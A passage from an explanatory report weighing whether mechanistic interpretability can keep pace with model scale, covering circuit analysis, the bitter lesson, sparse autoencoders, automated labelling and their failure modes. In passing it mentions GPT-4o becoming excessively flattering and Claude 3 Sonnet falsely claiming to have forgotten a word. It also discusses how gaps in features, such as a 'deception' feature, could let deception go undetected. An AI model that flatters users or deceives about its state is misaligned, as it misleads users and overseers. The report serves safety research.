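| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than parameter count does. He adds that most deployed frontier models already use grouped-query attention or something similar, so they may be easier to study than people assume. The counts within each model family also don't rise steadily with model size. Only the Pythia and Qwen circuits for repeated patterns grew, and they grew little compared with the models.

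This result is uncertain for several reasons. The two families differ in training data and training recipe as well as attention, and Venkatesh concedes that only matched models could isolate the cause. In the Qwen models, one set of keys and values serves six or seven heads, so disabling it affects all of them, which may account for some of the concentration. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for the Mary sentences and for facts is in the first layer. Disabling something there might damage the model's handling of text in general, and Venkatesh's controls were in other layers. For the smallest Qwen model on facts, the paper gives a count of one in its table and eight in its text.

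Even if the result holds up, it concerns only where a circuit is. Lieberum and colleagues got stuck on what the circuit's parts represent in Chinchilla. Neither Venkatesh nor Zimmermann and colleagues counted how many behaviours a model has, so the growth in that number is still the better reason to think that larger models take more work to analyse.

### What happens when a program does 90% of the work

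The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose somebody wants to explain 1,000 behaviours of a model and each takes 400 hours of skilled work. That makes 400,000 hours, or 200 researcher-years at 2,000 hours a year. If a program takes over 90% of the work, the bill falls to 20 researcher-years, which is within reach of a good-sized team. But if the next model has ten times as many behaviours, the bill goes back up to 200. In general,

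human work = number of behaviours × hours per behaviour × share of the work left to people

To keep the human work at 20 years for the model with 10,000 behaviours, the program would have to do over 99% of the total. After another tenfold increase, it would have to do over 99.9%. Programs such as ACDC are far from this because they automate only the patching. If explaining is, say, a third of the work, no improvement in the search can reduce the human work by more than two thirds.

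One way to keep human work from growing with model size is to develop a method once and let computation apply it to every new model. Another is for people to read a fixed number of explanations, however many the program produces. If a safety team cares about 20 behaviours, reading their explanations takes 8,000 hours, or four researcher-years, whether the model has 1,000 behaviours or a million. The approach only works if the hours per behaviour stay constant and the team knows which 20 to choose. Ruthenis similarly hopes that his readable model of the world will have a top-down structure, so that people can go straight to the part they need.

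People's time could also matter less if AI agents did the work, because more computation would then provide more labour. Oxford AIGI's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a plan for such an agent. Given a correction in ordinary language, it would guess which internal parts encode the mistake, use circuit-finding tools to locate them, and then choose among several ways to edit the model. But an agent that can do the hardest part of interpretability research might arrive only when AI can do most other research too, and by then the models that need explaining would be far more capable. The claim about researchers' time therefore seems right for now, but may stop being right around the time explanations are most needed.

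### Can computation do the job instead?

When Arora made his argument, he had in mind *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). In that paper, Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained another model of about the same size to write the descriptions. They report that the descriptions match a human expert's on automated measures and are cheap to produce.

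Arora likes this approach because more compute can produce better explanations. A program can generate many candidate descriptions of a neuron, test how well each one predicts when the neuron fires, and keep the best. Descriptions can be as long as necessary, so if a neuron responds to two unrelated things, its description can name both.

But describing neurons automatically is a different job from the one Wang and colleagues did. A list of accurate descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 small would still not explain how the model gets from two names to "Mary", because that requires knowing how the parts affect one another. Arora can accept that limitation because he requires only an account with predictive power, rather than a true account of the mechanism. Critics who want to replace manual circuit analysis with automatic description therefore need to argue that people don't need to know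 the mechanism, which is a separate claim from the one about labour.

Using computation also does not guarantee that a method scales. Some circuit-finding methods learn a separate number for every possible connection, which determines whether the connection stays in the circuit. Yin and colleagues note that when the circuit's parts are sparse autoencoder features, the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million possible connections between them, and two layers with 100,000 features each have 10 billion. Such a method could fail to keep up as models grow, even though it is automatic. The bitter lesson favours methods whose results keep improving as computation grows.

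The comparison with Sutton's cases is also strained, because researchers in those cases could tell which system was better. Chess and Go programs win or lose, and researchers can count a speech recogniser's errors, so search and learning had something to optimise. There is no agreed score for understanding. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that interpretability had always lacked consensus on definitions and measures, and two years later *Unboxing the Black Box* still described a field with no unified way to evaluate results. Arora suggests scoring explanations by how well they reconstruct the network's activations, as the next best thing to a known right answer. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt proposes training AI assistants to answer questions about other models, partly because this gives "grounded measures of progress". Either score could keep rising without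 anybody understanding the model better. Sutton's lesson is not clear-cut even for language models. Rogers (2026) quotes him as saying in September 2025 that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

### Would a few circuits be enough?

Some researchers reply that nobody needs to explain 1,000 behaviours, because a small share of a model's circuits probably accounts for most of what it does. If people can explain those circuits, they have a good chance of catching something like deception, which would presumably need many parts of the network to work together.

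The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* disagreed about what counts as explaining most of a model's work. The usual measure is how much of the model's prediction accuracy an explanation recovers, compared with a crude baseline. One participant pointed out that GPT-2 small is already most of the way from that baseline to GPT-4. An explanation could therefore recover 90% of GPT-4's performance and describe only things that much weaker models can also do. This participant estimated that recovering less than about 98% would be like falling back to GPT-3.5, but said the number needed checking. On that view, the dangerous abilities are in the last few percent, which the few big circuits are least likely to explain.

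Another participant replied that the larger model gets some crucial things right that the smaller model gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, so researchers could study those cases directly. This participant also thought that models probably consist of many dull rules of thumb that interact in complicated ways, and that explaining 99% of a model would be extraordinary.

Their best example of a thoroughly explained part is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that push the model away from the correct name in the Mary sentences. Later researchers studied it on ordinary text and concluded that its job is to suppress copying. This account explains 77% of the head's effect, or 30–40% in a more specific version. Explaining that much of one head in a small model took a dedicated research project.

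Hendrycks and Hiscott make a related objection. They accept that people can compress a model by picking out its core features, but they think this loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and risks often arise. Wang and colleagues' extra sentence about Mary showed the same weakness in their circuit on a small scale.

Whether a few circuits are enough depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how a model performs one particular task can mostly ignore the rest of the model, however many behaviours it has. But explaining the largest circuits gives little assurance to a developer who wants to rule out a harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Even the participant who defended partial explanations thought that listing a model's features to rule out deception would need something like 99.9% coverage. The bitter-lesson argument is therefore much stronger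 against using manual analysis to check a whole model than against using it to answer a specific question.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers want an explanation of a huge model to be both detailed and short enough for a person to keep in mind, and that these aims are incompatible however much work goes into the explanation. They suggest that it would have to fit in under a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size of a one-terabyte model. If so short a description captured the model, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model to begin with. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who made the same point in 2018 when he said that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

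This is a good argument against a short and complete explanation of a whole model, but a much weaker one against explaining part of a model. The Mary circuit can be described in a paragraph because it covers one type of sentence, and nobody claims it could replace GPT-2 small.

An explanation also does not have to fit in a person's working memory. In his *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis points out that people understand very complex things, such as the economy or a large piece of software, by breaking them into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. An explanation with this structure could run to thousands of pages and still be usable, because nobody would have to read all of it. This assumes that a network's computations divide neatly into parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that a model contains processes humans can grasp,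 and superposition gives some reason to doubt it.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to the general claim that models are too complex to explain. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. "Designed" is an overstatement, since people design only the architecture and the training process. But researchers do have an advantage over biologists, because they can record every activation in a network, rerun it on the same input as often as they like, and change one part at a time.

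Hendrycks and Hiscott argue by analogy with other sciences. Meteorologists do not trace individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain behaviour neuron by neuron, so they think researchers should start from patterns across many neurons. They favour *representation engineering*, a method Hendrycks helped to develop that finds and adjusts such patterns directly. They also note that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than how they are organised. This is a problem for anyone trying to explain a model one part at a time, whether by hand or with a program. Sutton's lesson does not solve it, because more computation would not make a short explanation of a complicated system more complete.

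### Can findings made by hand feed general methods?

Potts also responds explicitly to the bitter-lesson objection that improvements to AI systems from interpretability will be highly customised, and that simple systems with more compute will overtake them. He denies that such improvements have to be customised, and gives positional encodings as an example.

Attention alone doesn't represent word order, so a transformer needs another signal for each token's position. Early transformers used *absolute* encodings, which give every position its own code. Potts says that researchers studied what transformers had learned, identified the limits of these codes, and developed schemes that scaled better and helped make today's very long inputs possible. Scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough. Here, careful study led to a more general method without anyone building in knowledge of language.

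Potts admits that this was interpretability only "in a broad sense", and it didn't require tracing a circuit. In an example closer to circuit analysis, he credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, a family of language models that process text without standard attention. Elhage and colleagues found those heads by taking apart a tiny model by hand. This manual work was done once, and the finding then informed the design of whole architectures.

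This is a good reply to the claim that manual analysis is useless, but it doesn't show that manual analysis can keep up. A finding that improves every later model does not explain any of them. It may even make the problem harder, since the improved models are more capable and still need explaining. Potts admits that he has no success story for safety, and gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became excessively flattering in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without finding any circuit.

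Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, claims that the bitter lesson supports its approach. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability during training to choose what a model learns from each example. In ordinary training, an example changes the weights in whatever way improves the output, and the developer has to accept all of the change or none of it. In Goodfire's example, a model trained on many texts that do arithmetic in the voice of a pirate gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the weight update down into automatically labeled features, and it wants developers to be able to keep the arithmetic and leave out the pirate speech.

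Goodfire says this puts it "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson", because it adds computation to backpropagation, the general procedure that training already uses, rather than writing human rules into the network. It also reports that if developers simply delete the pirate part of each update, the model learns it another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this, and that some of its methods have held up under substantial training in its own experiments. These are a company's claims about its own product plans, and the essay describes the work as being at an early stage.

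Goodfire's plan provides a score, which manual circuit analysis lacks. A developer can check whether the trained model has the intended properties, and so can tell whether the interpretability tools are improving. However, the plan depends on existing tools that label features automatically, and Goodfire says that designing whole circuits would require understanding them, a task at which the field is "only beginning to succeed". Goodfire is betting that computation can produce features worth labelling.

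## How does sparse dictionary learning turn compute into readable features?

Computation already produces millions of candidate features, mostly through *sparse dictionary learning*. This method takes a very large collection of activations and looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, from which any activation can be roughly reproduced by adding up a few. If superposition correctly describes language models, each activation is already a sum of this kind, and a good dictionary would recover the features in it. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of research on sparse coding, which began as a way to model how biological neurons represent natural images.

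### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder. The version below is the one that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each entry i in the dictionary:

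fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ. The maximum turns negative results into zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. The full list of these numbers is the *code* for x. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its number in the code and adds up the results, together with a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training then looks for the weights, constants and directions that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over the whole collection:

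loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of each feature's activity multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖. Without the length factor, training could halve every number in the code and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

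### An example in the plane

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, so that it is a point in the plane, and that the dictionary has three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

This is a small example of superposition, with three features in two dimensions. The activation (2, 0) has the code (2, 0, 0), since 2d₁ = (2, 0). But the code (3, 1, 1) also works, because 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = (3 − 0.5 − 0.5, 0.87 − 0.87) = (2, 0). The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three numbers in a code gives the same point. These codes therefore have the same reconstruction error and differ only in their penalty, which is 2λ for (2, 0, 0), 5λ for (3, 1, 1) and (2 + 3t)λ in general. The penalty is lowest at t = 0, which gives the code (2, 0, 0).

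An encoder can find this code in one step. If its weights are the three directions and its constants are zero, it computes 2, −1 and −1, and taking the maximum of each value and zero gives (2, 0, 0).

The penalty also makes feature activations too small. With only the first feature active, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. At λ = 0.4, training would push f down to 1.8, although the correct value is 2. Researchers call this *shrinkage*, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms SAEs regardless of compute.

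Another side effect appears when the dictionary has spare entries. Reconstructing the activation d₁ + d₂ takes two features, at a penalty of 2λ. Because this activation is at distance 1 from the origin, a fourth direction pointing straight at it would reconstruct it with a single feature, at a penalty of λ. If the two features often occur together, adding an entry for the combination lowers the training loss. For example, a dictionary with entries for "red" and "square" might acquire one for "red square".

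Later designs avoid shrinkage by changing how they enforce sparsity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, uses a design called TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers in the code, sets the rest to zero, and needs no sparsity penalty. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU design sets a feature's activation to zero when it falls below that feature's own threshold, and penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

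### What computation replaces

Researchers don't have to specify in advance which features an SAE should learn. To find a direction for deception with older methods, a researcher would typically collect examples of text with and without deception, compare the activations, and repeat this for each new concept. Templeton and colleagues say dictionary learning has to be run only once to produce millions of features, after which one or a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find the relevant ones. When they told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, it claimed to have forgotten. One of the features active just before the reply was for inner conflicts and dilemmas, which they might not have thought to look for.

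They also cite Othello-GPT, a small transformer that plays the board game Othello, as a case where people looked for the wrong thing. Researchers first assumed that it recorded whether each square held a black or a white piece, but it recorded whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Templeton and colleagues say dictionary learning would not have relied on this assumption, which is very close to Sutton's advice that methods, not people, should do the searching. But avoiding human assumptions doesn't guarantee that a method finds the features that are there, and the same paper cites a research report whose title says that SAEs found only 9 of the 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT.

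People still choose the layer, the text that supplies the activations, the size of the dictionary and how sparse it should be, but the rest is computation. A standard SAE needs compute roughly proportional to the number of features times the amount of text, and researchers can increase both without extra thought.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2023, Anthropic researchers used an SAE to extract readable features from a one-layer transformer. Many people doubted that the method would work on a production model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs of three sizes on the *residual stream*, the running total that passes from layer to layer, at a point halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

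Many of the features were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Working features | Rarest concepts with an even chance of their own feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

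The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 12 times as many working features. The test for dead features is also imprecise, since it would usually count a good feature as dead if it represented something that occurs once in 20 million tokens.

Many of the working features are easy to interpret. One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including English, Chinese, Greek and Vietnamese, and on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. The features also don't just duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

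A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, which they had trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the features were dead, compared with up to 90% in other runs without countermeasures. To prevent dead features, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. The comparison with Anthropic is rough, because the models and dictionary sizes differ, but it suggests that dead features became rarer mainly because of better design rather than more compute.

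### Google's open dictionaries

Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic could not build much on these results, because the models were proprietary. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024). They have over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. The individual dictionaries are much smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, ranging from about 16,000 to 1 million features, but they cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. For the 27-billion-parameter model, they cover three layers.

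Training the SAEs took more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The team trained each SAE on between 4 and 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (over 20 million gigabytes), because regenerating them for every experiment would have cost more. Together, the SAEs have hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than the models they describe.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It was released in December 2025, according to the *Gemma-3-27B* page on Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features. The standard dictionaries have 16,000 or 256,000 features, and four layers of each model also have dictionaries with a million. Each dictionary has a second version, adjusted on the chat model's replies to users.

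The release also includes dictionaries that span several layers, and researchers use some of them for attribution graphs. In a simple implementation, the compute for these dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made this growth roughly linear by skipping inactive features, but the number of parameters still grows quadratically. They trained the version covering all layers only for the two smallest models.

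The widest open dictionaries in both Gemma releases have a million features, a small fraction of the number in dictionaries that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained on a single layer by mid-2024. But most users may not need the widest dictionaries. For finding features connected with a behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with 262,000 features and 30 to 60 active at a time.

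### What the scaling laws imply

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts how the error falls as the size or compute of a system grows. Gao and colleagues fitted one to their GPT-4 dictionaries. If n is the number of features and k the number active on each token, then

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation. With k = 32, this simplifies to

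error ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

A dictionary of 16 million features would have an error of about 0.30. Enlarging it 64 times, to about a billion features, would reduce the error to 0.25. According to the formula, the error cannot fall below 0.20 at this level of sparsity. The billion-feature figure extrapolates beyond the sizes they trained, but the slow improvement is not limited to GPT-4. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to numerical representations of scientific papers and found exponents between 0.12 and 0.18. At those rates, halving the error takes roughly 50 to 300 times as many features.

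Larger dictionaries also need more text. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Compute per token grows in proportion to n, so total compute grows roughly as n^1.65, and the step from 0.30 to 0.25 would take about 950 times as much compute. In a series of models with the same design as GPT-4 but different sizes, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

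The average error is a poor guide to how well a dictionary captures any particular concept. Templeton and colleagues studied rare features by checking which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own feature, using 100 to 200 examples of each. The result depended largely on how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when it occurred about once per N tokens, or slightly less often, where N is the number of working features. The last column of the table above uses this rule.

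By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features, roughly 83 times as many as Templeton and colleagues' largest run achieved. They reason that an SAE must see a feature some fixed number of times to learn it, so the text it needs would grow in proportion to the dictionary's size and the compute would grow with its square. One layer would then take nearly 7,000 times the compute of that run. If the text grew at the slower rate Gao and colleagues report, the figure would be about 1,500 times, but they warn that this rate cannot last because each feature would end up learning from almost no tokens.

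Templeton and colleagues do not know how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, but they think the total is probably orders of magnitude more than they found. The model can list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. They estimate that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model did. They consider this untenable and conclude that the field needs much more efficient algorithms, such as one that runs only part of a very large dictionary on each activation.

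A dictionary can represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. Someone searching the dictionary for a New York City feature would still not find one.

Sparse dictionary learning only partly fits the bitter lesson. Dictionaries improve predictably as compute grows, which is the property Sutton looks for in a method. But a complete dictionary takes more compute than the model itself, and larger models need larger dictionaries, so compute for interpretability would have to outgrow compute for models. Developers can already get features for common concepts with a reasonable amount of compute. Features for rare concepts take much more, and developers may need them to check for unusual harmful behaviour.

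### The error that remains

Rare features missing from the dictionary are only one source of error. Gao and colleagues did not expect the floor of 0.20 in their formula. They suggest that activations contain other structure, possibly including noise, that a list of directions cannot capture efficiently. Some features may also not be single directions. Researchers have found circular features, such as those for the days of the week, which an SAE can only approximate with several entries.

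Language models may also spread one feature across several layers, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. They chose the residual stream partly to limit this problem, because it contains the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. A feature that later layers help to build will still look incomplete.

The encoder is another limit. In the example in the plane, the encoder that handled (2, 0) correctly gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the activation d₁ + d₂, which is half the correct values. Training can find a better compromise, but no encoder of this form gets every combination right, because the correct calculation for one feature depends on which others are present.

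How much the error matters depends on how researchers measure it. One common test replaces the real activation with the reconstruction and lets the language model continue running. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on this test, on a scale where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros. Zeros damage a model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well on that scale. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much training compute a model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction, and they found it was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

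The error also varies with the type of text. Lieberum and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's SAEs worked best on formulaic mathematics problems. They worked worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the training text was mostly English.

Lower reconstruction error does not guarantee more readable features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own entry, but would explain nothing. Templeton and colleagues tried a different penalty that improved their numerical measures but made the features harder to interpret, for reasons they did not understand. Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. A single feature for San Francisco in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.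 The eleven features may reflect distinctions the model makes, or they may partly result from the sparsity penalty, which favors using one feature for a combination of concepts over using several. Lieberum and colleagues think the second explanation is plausible, and say it is unclear whether this effect makes SAEs less useful.

### Automated labelling

A dictionary entry is a list of numbers, and someone has to work out what it represents. At one minute per feature, a person would need 100 years of full-time work to label the 12 million working features in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which covers one layer of one model. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels, a procedure called *automated labelling*.

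A program collects passages in which the feature fires and marks how strongly it fires on each token. A language model reads them and writes a description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". A second model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each token of new, unmarked passages. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description is no help. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one under study, for both jobs. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings* used GPT-4o to write the descriptions and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to make the predictions.

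Templeton and colleagues labelled 100 random features and 100 random neurons this way, and the features scored significantly higher on average. The Gemma Scope team compared three SAE designs using both human ratings and the same kind of correlation, and found little difference on either measure.

No typical score carries over from one study to another, because scores depend heavily on the test passages. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A model that labelled it "the word *stop*" would score highly, because the label covers every case in which the feature fires. The label also covers many cases in which the feature doesn't fire, but the test contains few of these unless researchers deliberately include them.

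Suppose the test has 1,000 tokens and the feature fires equally on five of them, all in "don't stop". If the word "stop" appears nowhere else, the label predicts every token correctly and scores 1. If "stop" also appears 15 times in other phrases, the score drops to about 0.5, even though the feature and the label are the same. Random text rarely contains such near misses, and Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

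Checking properly for false alarms means running a strong model over a lot of text for every feature, which Gao and colleagues found extremely compute-intensive. They instead used a program that needs less compute and describes each feature as a set of short token patterns with blanks. For one of the features they show, the patterns were right 97% of the time when they predicted that it would fire, but caught only 56% of the cases in which it did. For another, the two figures were 6% and 5%. They also reported that many randomly sampled activations of GPT-4's features did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

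Templeton and colleagues' test has the opposite gap, because it uses only passages in which a feature fires and so can't reveal relevant passages that the feature misses. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well a description of the feature fits about 1,000 such passages. For four features they had picked because their meanings were clear, the description fitted the strongest activations well and the weaker ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They found misses hard to measure at scale and made only a basic check, using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

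A harder test measures how well the language model works when it has to rely on the labels. Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small. They used their token patterns to predict which features should be active, rebuilt the activation from those predictions alone, and ran the rest of the model on it. The model predicted text better this way than with an explanation based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and larger, sparser dictionaries improved its predictions further. That baseline is weak, and the token patterns are cruder than descriptions in English. But the test penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and more compute improves the result.

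Even a good label may describe the text more than the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE features from a transformer with random weights can get automated interpretability scores similar to those from a trained model. The random transformer has learned nothing, so a high score alone does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

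## Are the learned features accurate and useful?

If features from a transformer with random weights can get good scores, researchers need other ways to judge a dictionary. They can test whether its features are the units the model computes with, or whether the features do a job, such as detecting harmful requests, better than a simpler method. A dictionary can pass one test and fail the other. Features the model never uses might still detect harmful requests, and a perfect list of the units it does use might include none that match what people mean by "harmful".

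### Do two training runs agree?

An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the *seed*. If a model had one correct list of features and SAEs found it, runs with different seeds would produce nearly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same effect in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs. The original design, which penalizes the size of feature activations, was more consistent than TopK, even at equal sparsity. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations but should not be seen as an exhaustive list of the features a model "truly" uses.

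In a follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. The features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text.

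Gerasimov and colleagues also used artificial data to show that two runs can find the same structure but learn entirely different features. Suppose a property occupies a plane within the activations. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees cover the plane, and so do three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. If each run learned one of these sets, no direction in one would closely match a direction in the other. The plane is part of the model, but the directions a run learns within it depend on the random seed, so a label for a single feature describes something partly arbitrary.

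### Splitting and absorption

Dictionary size also affects which features appear. The San Francisco feature that became eleven features in Anthropic's largest dictionary is an example of *splitting*. In a related problem, *absorption*, a general feature stops firing in cases that a more specific feature covers, which is harder to notice.

The sparsity penalty encourages a general feature to stay silent when a more specific one is active. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. Text about a cat activates "animal", and text about a dog activates both. If the dictionary has one entry for each direction, reconstructing the dog text exactly takes two features, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dog entry instead points along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, that entry alone can reconstruct the dog text exactly, at a penalty of about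 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, in which the "animal" feature is silent whenever the animal is a dog. An encoder can silence it in one step, by subtracting the dog direction from the weights of the animal feature.

The animal feature would still fire on cats, horses and fish, and a language model that read those passages would label it "animals". A user could not tell from the label that the feature misses dogs. A similar gap in a feature labelled "deception" would matter a great deal. Larger dictionaries contain more specific entries, so such gaps have more chances to occur.

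### Known answers and random directions

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead made artificial activations from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, formed by adding together an average of 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity, then counted how many of the original directions each one found.

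When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of activations, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, the most common feature was active in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. All four designs then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare concepts also lacked their own features in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, but those were much too small, whereas this dictionary had exactly the right number of entries.

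TopK did best in this test, although Paulo and Belrose found it the less consistent design on real models. If real activations were built like the artificial ones with equally common features, TopK would recover their features and its training runs would agree. The runs don't agree, so either TopK misses most of the features in a real model or those features are not separate directions of this kind.

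Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether training is responsible for the good scores that SAEs get on real models. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions and another froze the encoder weights. The third, called *soft-frozen*, let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

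The researchers scored the SAEs on reconstruction and causal editing, among other measures. In the editing test, they swapped feature values to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checked that it still gave French as the language spoken in Paris.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
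| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The reconstruction column is for JumpReLU and the editing column for BatchTopK, and sparsity varies slightly between entries. On automated labelling, where guessing scores 0.5, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. When a single feature was used to identify a concept such as the language of a text, the version with a completely frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE.

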